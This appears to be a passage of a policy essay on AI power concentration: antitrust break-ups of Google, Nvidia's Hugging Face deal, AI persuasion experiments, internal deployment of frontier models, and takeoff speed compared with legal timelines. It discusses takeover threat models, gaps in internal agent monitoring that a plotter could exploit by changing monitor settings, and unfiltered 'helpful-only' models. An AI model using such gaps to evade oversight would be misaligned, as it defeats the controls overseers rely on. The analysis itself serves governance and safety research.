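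Brinkema relied on an earlier ruling against Microsoft, which requires a "significant causal connection" between illegal conduct and a monopoly before a court breaks up a company. According to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*, she also questioned during the trial whether there was a credible buyer for AdX and said the market was changing too fast to predict.

Two critics interviewed in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) disagree about who was at fault for Google avoiding a breakup. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accuses both judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator at Princeton, blames the enforcers for bringing too little engineering evidence. He points out that if Gemini rewrites code as well as Google claims, separating the advertising software should not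 take long.

Brinkema also wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a forced sale, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. But distrust of what an owner might do later is the main reason to separate companies to guard against a power grab. On her reasoning, a US court would not split Gemini from Android as a precaution, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring it.

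### What Apple's choice of Gemini reveals

In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini to power Siri and other AI features. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of what Google pays Apple to be the default search engine.

Kshirsagar offers two readings of Apple's contract with Google. Models may be turning into a commodity, which Apple can buy from the cheapest supplier, as it buys screens. Bloomberg reported that Google won the contract partly on price. Alternatively, Apple may have been unable to build a competitive model despite its money and billions of devices, which would be discouraging for any start-up. Both could be true if models are interchangeable but only developers backed by Google, Microsoft or Amazon can make them.

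The search payment and the Gemini fee are a weak guide because they measure different things. The search payment is a share of advertising revenue, so it depends on how much money searches in Safari make. The Gemini fee may be low because Google gains something else from the deal, such as keeping OpenAI out of Siri. Kshirsagar suggests looking instead at whether the leading models converge, whether large customers switch models because of price or ability, and whether Apple keeps investing in its own models. If models are interchangeable, he would direct competition policy at infrastructure, distribution and data. If Apple simply fell behind, he would consider requiring companies to share data or make their systems work together.

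Apple has kept control of its users. It plans to run Gemini on its own servers, where it can decide what data the model receives and how it behaves. If a law separating cloud from models covered private data centres, Apple would have to give up either those servers or its in-house models. It could give up the models, keep licensing Gemini, and remain between the model's developer and the user.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

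Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give the leading chip company a channel to software developers. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, which holds at least three million models, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. None of the three cuts would block the purchase.

US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", NDTV reports. The question is part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Neither inquiry has led to a lawsuit, and it is possible that neither will.

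Ten civil society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate. They fear that Europe would replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on one company's chips, as Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust*. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, too little to trigger an automatic EU merger review, which normally requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €250 million. In 2024 the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another small company, after Italy referred it. Nvidia challenged that review, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026.

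Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips and clouds. Jensen Huang, who made that pledge as chief executive, resigned in November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports uncertainty about whether his successor will support open models as strongly. An executive's promise is weaker protection than a condition an authority can enforce.

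Nvidia would gain more influence over which models developers find than over how they use them. It could rank models that suit its chips higher in search results, as some bloggers fear, though nobody has shown that it plans to. Models that developers had already downloaded would keep working whatever Nvidia did.

### Persuasion by the millions

A channel that reaches most of a country's voters could also influence their opinions. Hadshar found little analysis of how AI might do this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford have since measured one part of it in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

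In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader and rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

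| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still led by 4.1 points after 43 of them had practised against it. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The researchers attribute its advantage mostly to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 compared with 12 for the slowed version. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

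In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a September 2026 follow-up with participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Any lasting effect on donations was also too small to detect.

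The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in a text conversation, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect elections. Participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes. Nobody argued the other side, and the researchers did not measure votes. If a tenth of a country's adults had one such conversation and the 1.9-point effect held, average opinion would differ by only about 0.2 points some months later. If repeated conversations kept the effect near 12.9 points, the difference would be about 1.3 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repetition would do this.

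They also point out that reach can matter more than persuasiveness, which makes distribution channels important. A campaign has to find voters and hold their attention, while the owner of a popular assistant already reaches them through it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

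### Surveillance and dependence

An assistant could also be used for surveillance. A cloud company often cannot read its customers' data, but an assistant that summarises email has to read the email. The assistant's owner, or a government that could command the owner, might use it to identify a journalist's sources or the organisers of a protest.

Dependence would develop more slowly and be harder to reverse. If one company supplied a ministry's email, documents and assistant, officials would receive much of their information through its software. The company could slant the summaries they read, or threaten to withdraw the service during a crisis. Businesses that rely on the same software could face the same threat and might be reluctant to oppose the company.

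Channel owners can also obstruct a power grab, for example by removing a plotter's app from their stores, as Apple and Google removed Parler. This protection is stronger when several companies own channels, because a plotter who controlled one would not control the others.

### Who would gain from a separated stack

Separation would probably shift bargaining power towards channel owners if it attracted new developers. Suppose a phone maker earns $10 billion a year from an assistant that uses the best available model, and would earn $9 billion with the next best. It would pay at most $1 billion more for the best one. If a new developer offered a model that would bring in $9.8 billion, the most the phone maker would pay extra for the best one would fall to $0.2 billion, and it would keep the other $0.8 billion. A developer with a large lead could still charge a high price.

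This would make channel owners richer and more influential, but it would not give them decisive capability. A phone maker with a licensed model could sway its users but could not out-hack a government, though it might become a valuable partner for a developer that could.

A fourth separation, between channels and models, would do little to prevent manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercially available models and written instructions, so a channel owner could do the same with a model it licensed. The separation could also weaken independent developers. A broad version would take the ChatGPT app away from OpenAI, which would then have to rely on Apple, Google and Microsoft to reach customers.

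Access rules would address the bargaining problem with fewer drawbacks than separation. They could ban exclusive deals and payments for default placement, let rival assistants use the same phone functions as the platform owner's assistant, and let users move their data to other services. The EU's Digital Markets Act already puts special duties on the largest platforms, including rules on default browsers and app stores. However, sharing personal data with more companies would create more opportunities for surveillance, so users should decide who receives it.

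Hidden influence needs to be inspected. Brinkema's order that Google record why each advertisement won could be a model for AI assistants. Their owners would record the instructions they gave on political subjects, and an independent auditor would check the records. Auditors of a persuasive AI system would face the same difficulty the Justice Department raised in the advertising case, when it warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*.

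A narrow version of the fourth cut would still make sense for Google, the only company that combines a frontier model with a dominant search engine, browser and phone operating system. If Gemini gained a large secret lead, Google could use those products to reach much of the world's population without another company's agreement. If Gemini were separated from them, its owner would need that agreement, but would also lose the advertising income that helps pay for Gemini's training.

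## Frontier models kept for internal use

A developer can gain power from a strong model without releasing it. It can use the model inside the company for research, security work or strategy, and sell a weaker one or nothing. Researchers call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing it, predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally first.

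Structural separation would do little about frontier models kept for internal use, because developers don't sell them. A developer that withholds its best model from all customers complies with a nondiscrimination rule because it treats them all alike. Even if it owned no chips, data centres or distribution channels, it could still train and use the model on rented computers, and an equal-access rule would help it rent them.

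Regulators have a similar difficulty. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model kept inside the company gets none of the user reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that a released model attracts. Outsiders therefore know only what the company chooses to tell them.

### The gap before release

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). More recent gaps seem shorter. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI may have used it for longer. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI apparently put GPT-5.5 to work inside the company before releasing it, and Anthropic did the same with two versions of Opus, 4.6 and 4.7. It also notes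 that a developer can keep a model internal permanently.

Anthropic came close to keeping Claude Mythos Preview for internal use only. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic then gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release.

These dates are known only because the developers eventually announced the models. A model that stayed secret would have no known dates, so the longest gap may be missing from the record.

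Even after a model is released, people inside the company may be able to do much more with it than the public can. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the training and filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

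### AI's share of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level below full autonomy, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this level accounted for less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

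Anthropic calculated the figure from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models made the ratings. Those models may have overrated Claude's contribution, and an outsider could check this only with access to the same records.

The share of research work Claude does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. The speedup could be larger than these figures if Claude also saved people time on the tasks they share with it.

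OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday, or about one agent running day and night for each researcher. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has other bottlenecks, including compute.

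The evidence that research as a whole has become much faster is weaker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, agrees that researchers have become noticeably more productive, but thinks the gain is probably too small to greatly speed up progress.

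Large gains could still arrive before AI does all the work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends preparing for one.

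Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, according to Tom's Hardware. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Neither Anthropic's figures nor OpenAI's show how much compute ran models that customers could not use.

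### Fewer people inside the company

Large projects used to need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks (30,000 × 168 ÷ 40). An hour of an agent's work may be worth far less than an hour of a scientist's, but managers do not have to persuade an agent that the project is right.

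According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and has warned that this would bring risks such as authoritarian surveillance. 80,000 Hours expects AI to replace entry-level staff first, leaving organisations top-heavy, with managers supervising many AI agents.

Forethought imagines a developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The system would then obey harmful orders that the engineers might have refused. Forethought also warns that executives could reserve the best model for themselves and give security or productivity as the reason.

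Fewer staff would also mean fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose that each person who works with an unrestricted model has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a plot, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, somebody would almost certainly report it. With 100, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 10 it is less than 10 per cent. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why whistleblower protection laws are less effective when fewer people could report a plot.

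Automated monitoring cannot fully replace them. Anthropic screens every action its agents take on the platform, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. This monitoring is designed to catch agents that behave dangerously, so it might miss an agent that faithfully carried out a plotter's instructions, especially if the plotter could change the monitor's settings.

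A developer that fears theft of its model should limit access, but doing so puts control of the model in fewer hands and weakens accountability. One solution is to separate permission to use the model from permission to inspect how others use it. A small group could operate the strongest model while a larger group, including people outside the company, reads the logs. Forethought recommends security that senior executives cannot override, and that security would have to protect the logs too.

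### The case for withholding

Anthropic had a strong reason not to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help, and Anthropic argued that general access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Releasing it to defenders first gave them time to repair flaws. A rule that required immediate release, or equal access for every customer, would have given attackers access as early as defenders.

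But the same decision left Anthropic and its chosen partners with a capability that others lacked. Commercial motives could lead to the same result. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. An outsider who knows only that a company has withheld a model cannot tell whether it did so to protect the public, preserve its lead or pursue a more harmful aim.

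Safety is a stronger reason to restrict access to a model than to conceal it. Anthropic could tell a regulator what Mythos Preview could do, and let independent experts test it, without giving attackers access. News of a powerful hidden model may still encourage rivals to rush and thieves to try to steal it, which is a reason to keep such reports confidential.

### What separation would change

A developer without a rich parent company might have to release its best model sooner. Suppose a developer has fixed costs of $30 billion a year. After the cost of serving customers, its old model brings in $20 billion a year and its new one would bring in $35 billion. The developer would make $5 billion a year if it sold the new model and lose $10 billion a year if it kept it for internal use. With $20 billion in cash, it could cover that loss for two years. A parent that earned $100 billion a year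 elsewhere could cover it indefinitely.

Competition could add much more pressure. If a rival released a model as good as the secret one, the developer's income from its old model might fall to $5 billion. The developer would then lose $25 billion a year and run out of cash in less than ten months. It would face this pressure whether or not it was part of a larger company, so separation would increase the pressure only if it brought more strong developers into the market.

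The leading independent developers also have substantial funds. Anthropic, for example, could cover a $10 billion annual loss from its cash reserves for years. Its take-or-pay contracts could make internal use more attractive in a slump, because it would already have paid for the computers that customers no longer needed.

Separation would also mean that another company ran the developer's computers. An independent host might notice heavy computing with unusually little customer traffic, though ordinary training looks much the same. When a developer rents from several cloud providers, as Anthropic does, each sees only part of its activity. A regulator that collected usage totals from every host would see more than any one provider.

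An integrated company has more ways to profit from a model it does not sell. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's prediction that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to choose what to show each user. If the social network and the model had different owners, the network would have to buy that service under a contract, and a second company would know something about the model's abilities. None of the three cuts would put the model and the social network under different owners, because a social network is a channel and none of the cuts separates models from channels.

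### Reporting rules

Several laws already address internal use, but they give regulators an incomplete view. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison from January 2026.

| Rule | How far it covers internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for some scientific research | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
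| California's SB 53 | Covers it, but does not define "extensive" internal use | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments; most incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covers it, with the same undefined term | Quarterly summaries; most incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Requires developers to take part, but bans only non-compliant release | Code, training data and models on request |

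The federal proposal gives regulators the deepest access, but they have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators lack the information that would show that a secret model falls under the law. California and New York require developers to report regularly, but the reports are summaries that neither state can independently verify. Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure.

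Delaney and colleagues propose a faster schedule, under which a developer would send regulators a full new safety case within 14 days of a change that significantly undermined the previous one, and a report at least every three months. If the 14-day deadline had applied to Mythos Preview from the day internal access began, regulators would have received the new safety case by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

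The most useful facts for assessing the risk of a power grab would be who can use the strongest model, how much compute they can use for it and how far it surpasses public models. Charnock and colleagues list all three as possible disclosures, but only the gap in ability is among the four they would prioritise. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report the number of people at each level of access in a confidential annex about insider threats. Such an annex might expose a rogue employee, but a chief executive planning a coup could influence its contents.

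### Outside evaluators and shared access

Evaluators who work inside a company can check what its reports leave out. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment to compare companies, according to Charnock and colleagues. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to admit evaluators from several organisations.

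All of this access is voluntary, and a company with something to hide could end it. Reviews can also lag behind the models. METR's updated review of Anthropic's February risk report did not cover Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had been using that model since February. US nuclear regulation is a stricter precedent. Inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. A comparable rule for AI would give evaluators a legal right to enter, continuous access to usage logs and the power to report their findings without the company's permission.

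IFP, a Washington think tank, would go beyond inspection. If automated research crossed a defined risk threshold, its proposal would encourage developers to shift compute and staff to serving customers and building applications, or to making AI research safer. Serving more customers would directly counter the tendency to keep capability inside the company.

OpenAI's experience shows why such a rule would have to cover total compute, not just one model. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop and kept most of the computing power in research. Those figures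 imply that Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to share capabilities with several independent parties. A national cybersecurity agency, auditors who answer to the legislature and a rival developer's security team could all use a withheld model to look for hidden loyalties or repair flaws that the model's owner might exploit. Each additional user makes theft or misuse more likely, so the number would have to stay small. The developer should not be the only one choosing the users, which is how Anthropic picked its partners for Mythos Preview.

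Separation could strengthen this remedy because an independent cloud company could host a secure copy of the model for the outside users, under a contract the developer could not cancel. If those users reached the model through the developer's servers, the developer could cut them off when they were most needed. The users would also have to answer to different authorities, because a president who controlled all of them could take the model for the government's exclusive use.

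## Speed of AI progress against the speed of legal remedies

A developer can admit outside evaluators within weeks, but a court or legislature needs years to break up a company. The delay matters little if AI advances slowly, but with rapid progress the leading developer could gain decisive capability while the ownership of its data centres is still in dispute.

### How long a break-up takes

To split a company, the US government can sue under antitrust law, but it must first prove illegal conduct. Congress can also pass a statute that separates the layers whether or not anyone has broken the law. The table covers four lawsuits but not the investigations that came before them.

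| Case | Filed | Liability | Remedy decided | Months from filing to remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | No ruling; settled in January 1982 | August 1982 | 93 | Split on 1 January 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | 54 | Conduct rules only |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 58 | Conduct rules, still incomplete in late 2026 |
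| Google advertising | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | 43 | Conduct rules, due to take up to 15 months |

AT&T, which then ran most of America's telephone system, is the only company in the table that split up. It gave up its local telephone companies nine years after the government sued. Competition took longer to develop, with AT&T's share of long-distance revenue falling from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in June 2000 but suspended the order during the appeal, and the appeals court reversed it a year later.

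A ruling does not end a case either. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge in the Google search case was worried in October 2026 that preparations for the remedies were dragging on, nearly a year after his final orders. Both sides have appealed, and US enforcers want a stricter remedy, according to *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026).

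In the Google advertising case, Judge Brinkema found that moving software of comparable size had taken five to eight years, while Google could adopt the conduct rules within 15 months, according to National Law Review. If she had ordered Google in September 2026 to sell its advertising exchange, the move might have ended between 2031 and 2034.

Separation by statute would not require a trial over illegal conduct, but past separation laws have taken effect at very different speeds. The Banking Act of 1933 gave American banks one year to separate deposit-taking from most securities business. In July 2010, Congress passed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. Regulators finished the detailed rules in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply, or 2017 for some older investments.

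A law separating the AI stack might take three years in a fast case, with one year in Congress and two for the companies to sell the businesses they had to give up. A middle case might take five years, with 18 months in Congress, a year of rule-making and 30 months for the sales. A slow case might take ten years, with two in Congress, three for rule-making and lawsuits, and five for the technical separation. These durations are assumptions, and no legislature has yet tried to split Gemini from the data centres used to train it.

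### How fast AI is improving

METR tests models on tasks that people have also completed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

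The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months and 8-fold if it doubles every four. But part of the change in doubling time comes from better measurement. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work required judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's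 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Doublings in AI time horizons also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

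Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, shows steadier progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It was 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate is higher than before 2024 but has been roughly constant since, at least for the public models Epoch AI can test.

### The two clocks together

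The Google search case took about 58 months from filing to remedy. That is enough time for a little over 14 doublings if each takes four months, or a little over 8 if each takes seven months.

| Process | Months | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules in the advertising case, after the ruling | 15 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quick separation statute | 36 | 5.1 | 9 |
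| Google search case, filing to remedy | 58 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| Middling separation statute | 60 | 8.6 | 15 |
| Advertising case, if a sale had taken five years | 103 | 14.7 | 25.8 |
| Slow separation statute | 120 | 17.1 | 30 |

Extrapolating either trend gives an illustration rather than a forecast. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, 8 doublings would produce a model able to do work that takes a person about a year and a half (12 × 256 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year). Fourteen doublings would extend that to 98 years, and nobody has tasks that could test this. Because the two results differ by a factor of 64, a lawmaker who knew exactly how long a split would take would still know very little about how capable AI would be when the split was complete.

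This problem has already arisen in the Google search case. ChatGPT appeared 25 months after the government filed suit, and generative AI had changed the case by the time Judge Mehta chose a remedy.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Faster progress also makes a given lead more valuable. If the horizon doubles every four months, a four-month lead equals one doubling, but if progress is ten times as fast, the same lead equals ten.

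| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Doublings in four months | Leader's horizon compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 2 | 4 times |
| Five times as fast | About 24 days | 5 | 32 times |
| Ten times as fast | About 12 days | 10 | 1,024 times |

In the first row, a rival whose model handles 12-hour tasks faces a leader whose model handles 24-hour tasks. The rival can probably still check the leader's work and repair many of the flaws it finds. In the last row, the leader's model handles tasks of about six working years. It is hard to see how that rival could audit the leader, though a longer horizon is not the same as power over a government.

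The effect of a delay grows in the same way. If a court-ordered split distracted the leader for two months, its rivals would gain half a doubling on it at today's pace of progress and five doublings at ten times that pace.

### Slow, fast and very fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. For structural separation, the useful way to group takeoff speeds is by comparing how long takeoff lasts with how long legal processes take.

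In a slow takeoff, meaning one that lasts longer than a statute takes to work, companies can finish separating and markets can adjust. New developers have time to raise money and approach the frontier, and lawmakers can try conduct rules first and divide companies later if the rules fail. Waiting does little harm, so there is a good case for collecting evidence before accepting the disadvantages of a split.

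In a fast takeoff, lasting perhaps one to three years, a split has to be complete beforehand, because until the sale closes there is no independent cloud company that could refuse to cooperate. If a statute were introduced in January 2027, the split would be complete in January 2030 on a quick timeline and January 2032 on a moderate one. Lawmakers would therefore have to act on forecasts, since a law passed only after clear evidence of danger would still be in its divestiture period when it was needed.

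A very fast takeoff, over weeks or a few months, would end before any court could hold a trial. The outcome would depend on who owned what on the day it began and who could cut off the leader's access to computers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, argues that the first project to build superhuman AI could gain a decisive advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors". The project's power would depend on how fast progress ran, how long it lasted and how little the project relied on outsiders. Separation would affect the last factor, because a developer that rents its computers relies on an outsider. However, the host would have only weeks to notice and refuse service.

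OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power, so separating cloud providers from model developers would mainly change Google's position on that day.

### The dispute over which case is likely

The strongest new evidence for a faster takeoff is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers with access to internal data concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no clear bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi infers from this that, on a naive extrapolation, AI able to improve itself without people could be less than a year away.

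That reading relies heavily on an uncertain number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

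Even a doubled pace need not keep rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. In their version of the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, progress would keep accelerating, with no extra researchers or chips, if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
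- The proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on Epoch AI's index.
- The index points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 per unit of logarithmic progress. Algorithms that are ten times as efficient add about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10).

The middle number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came as its models rose about 16 points, which is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback is strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

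Their margin is thinner than it looks because it depends on algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the rate in one estimate they cite, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. If it grows 2.5-fold, the rate in another estimate they cite, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also list reasons why an acceleration might stall. Research may need more chips for experiments, easy improvements may run out, and local opposition may limit data-centre construction, having led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. They think a narrow acceleration, in tasks where a computer can check the answer, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That is less reassuring about the concentration of power than about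 the economy, because breaking into a computer is a task with a checkable result. AI could improve quickly at hacking even if it improved slowly at political strategy.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks are misleading. He compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter time horizons on real research work. From June to October, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

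OpenAI's November figures partly support Naam. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well short of the 12-hour horizon that METR had measured months earlier for a rival's model on its own tasks. But in March the agents had completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. At those modest success rates, the horizon at least doubled in seven months. Naam's case is therefore stronger on how able and reliable the agents are than on whether progress is slow.

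This evidence makes a fast takeoff a serious possibility but doesn't establish that one will happen. A very fast takeoff has the least support because it would need feedback well above the threshold and enough chips for experiments. A separation law that takes five years is suited to a slow takeoff and would need a different design to be useful in a faster one.

### Ways to gain time

Some timing considerations favor separation. Conduct rules take less time to write than a split takes to complete, but a regulator that needs months to investigate one refusal of service would fall behind a developer whose models improve every few weeks. Once a split is complete, an independent cloud company can refuse an order the same day.

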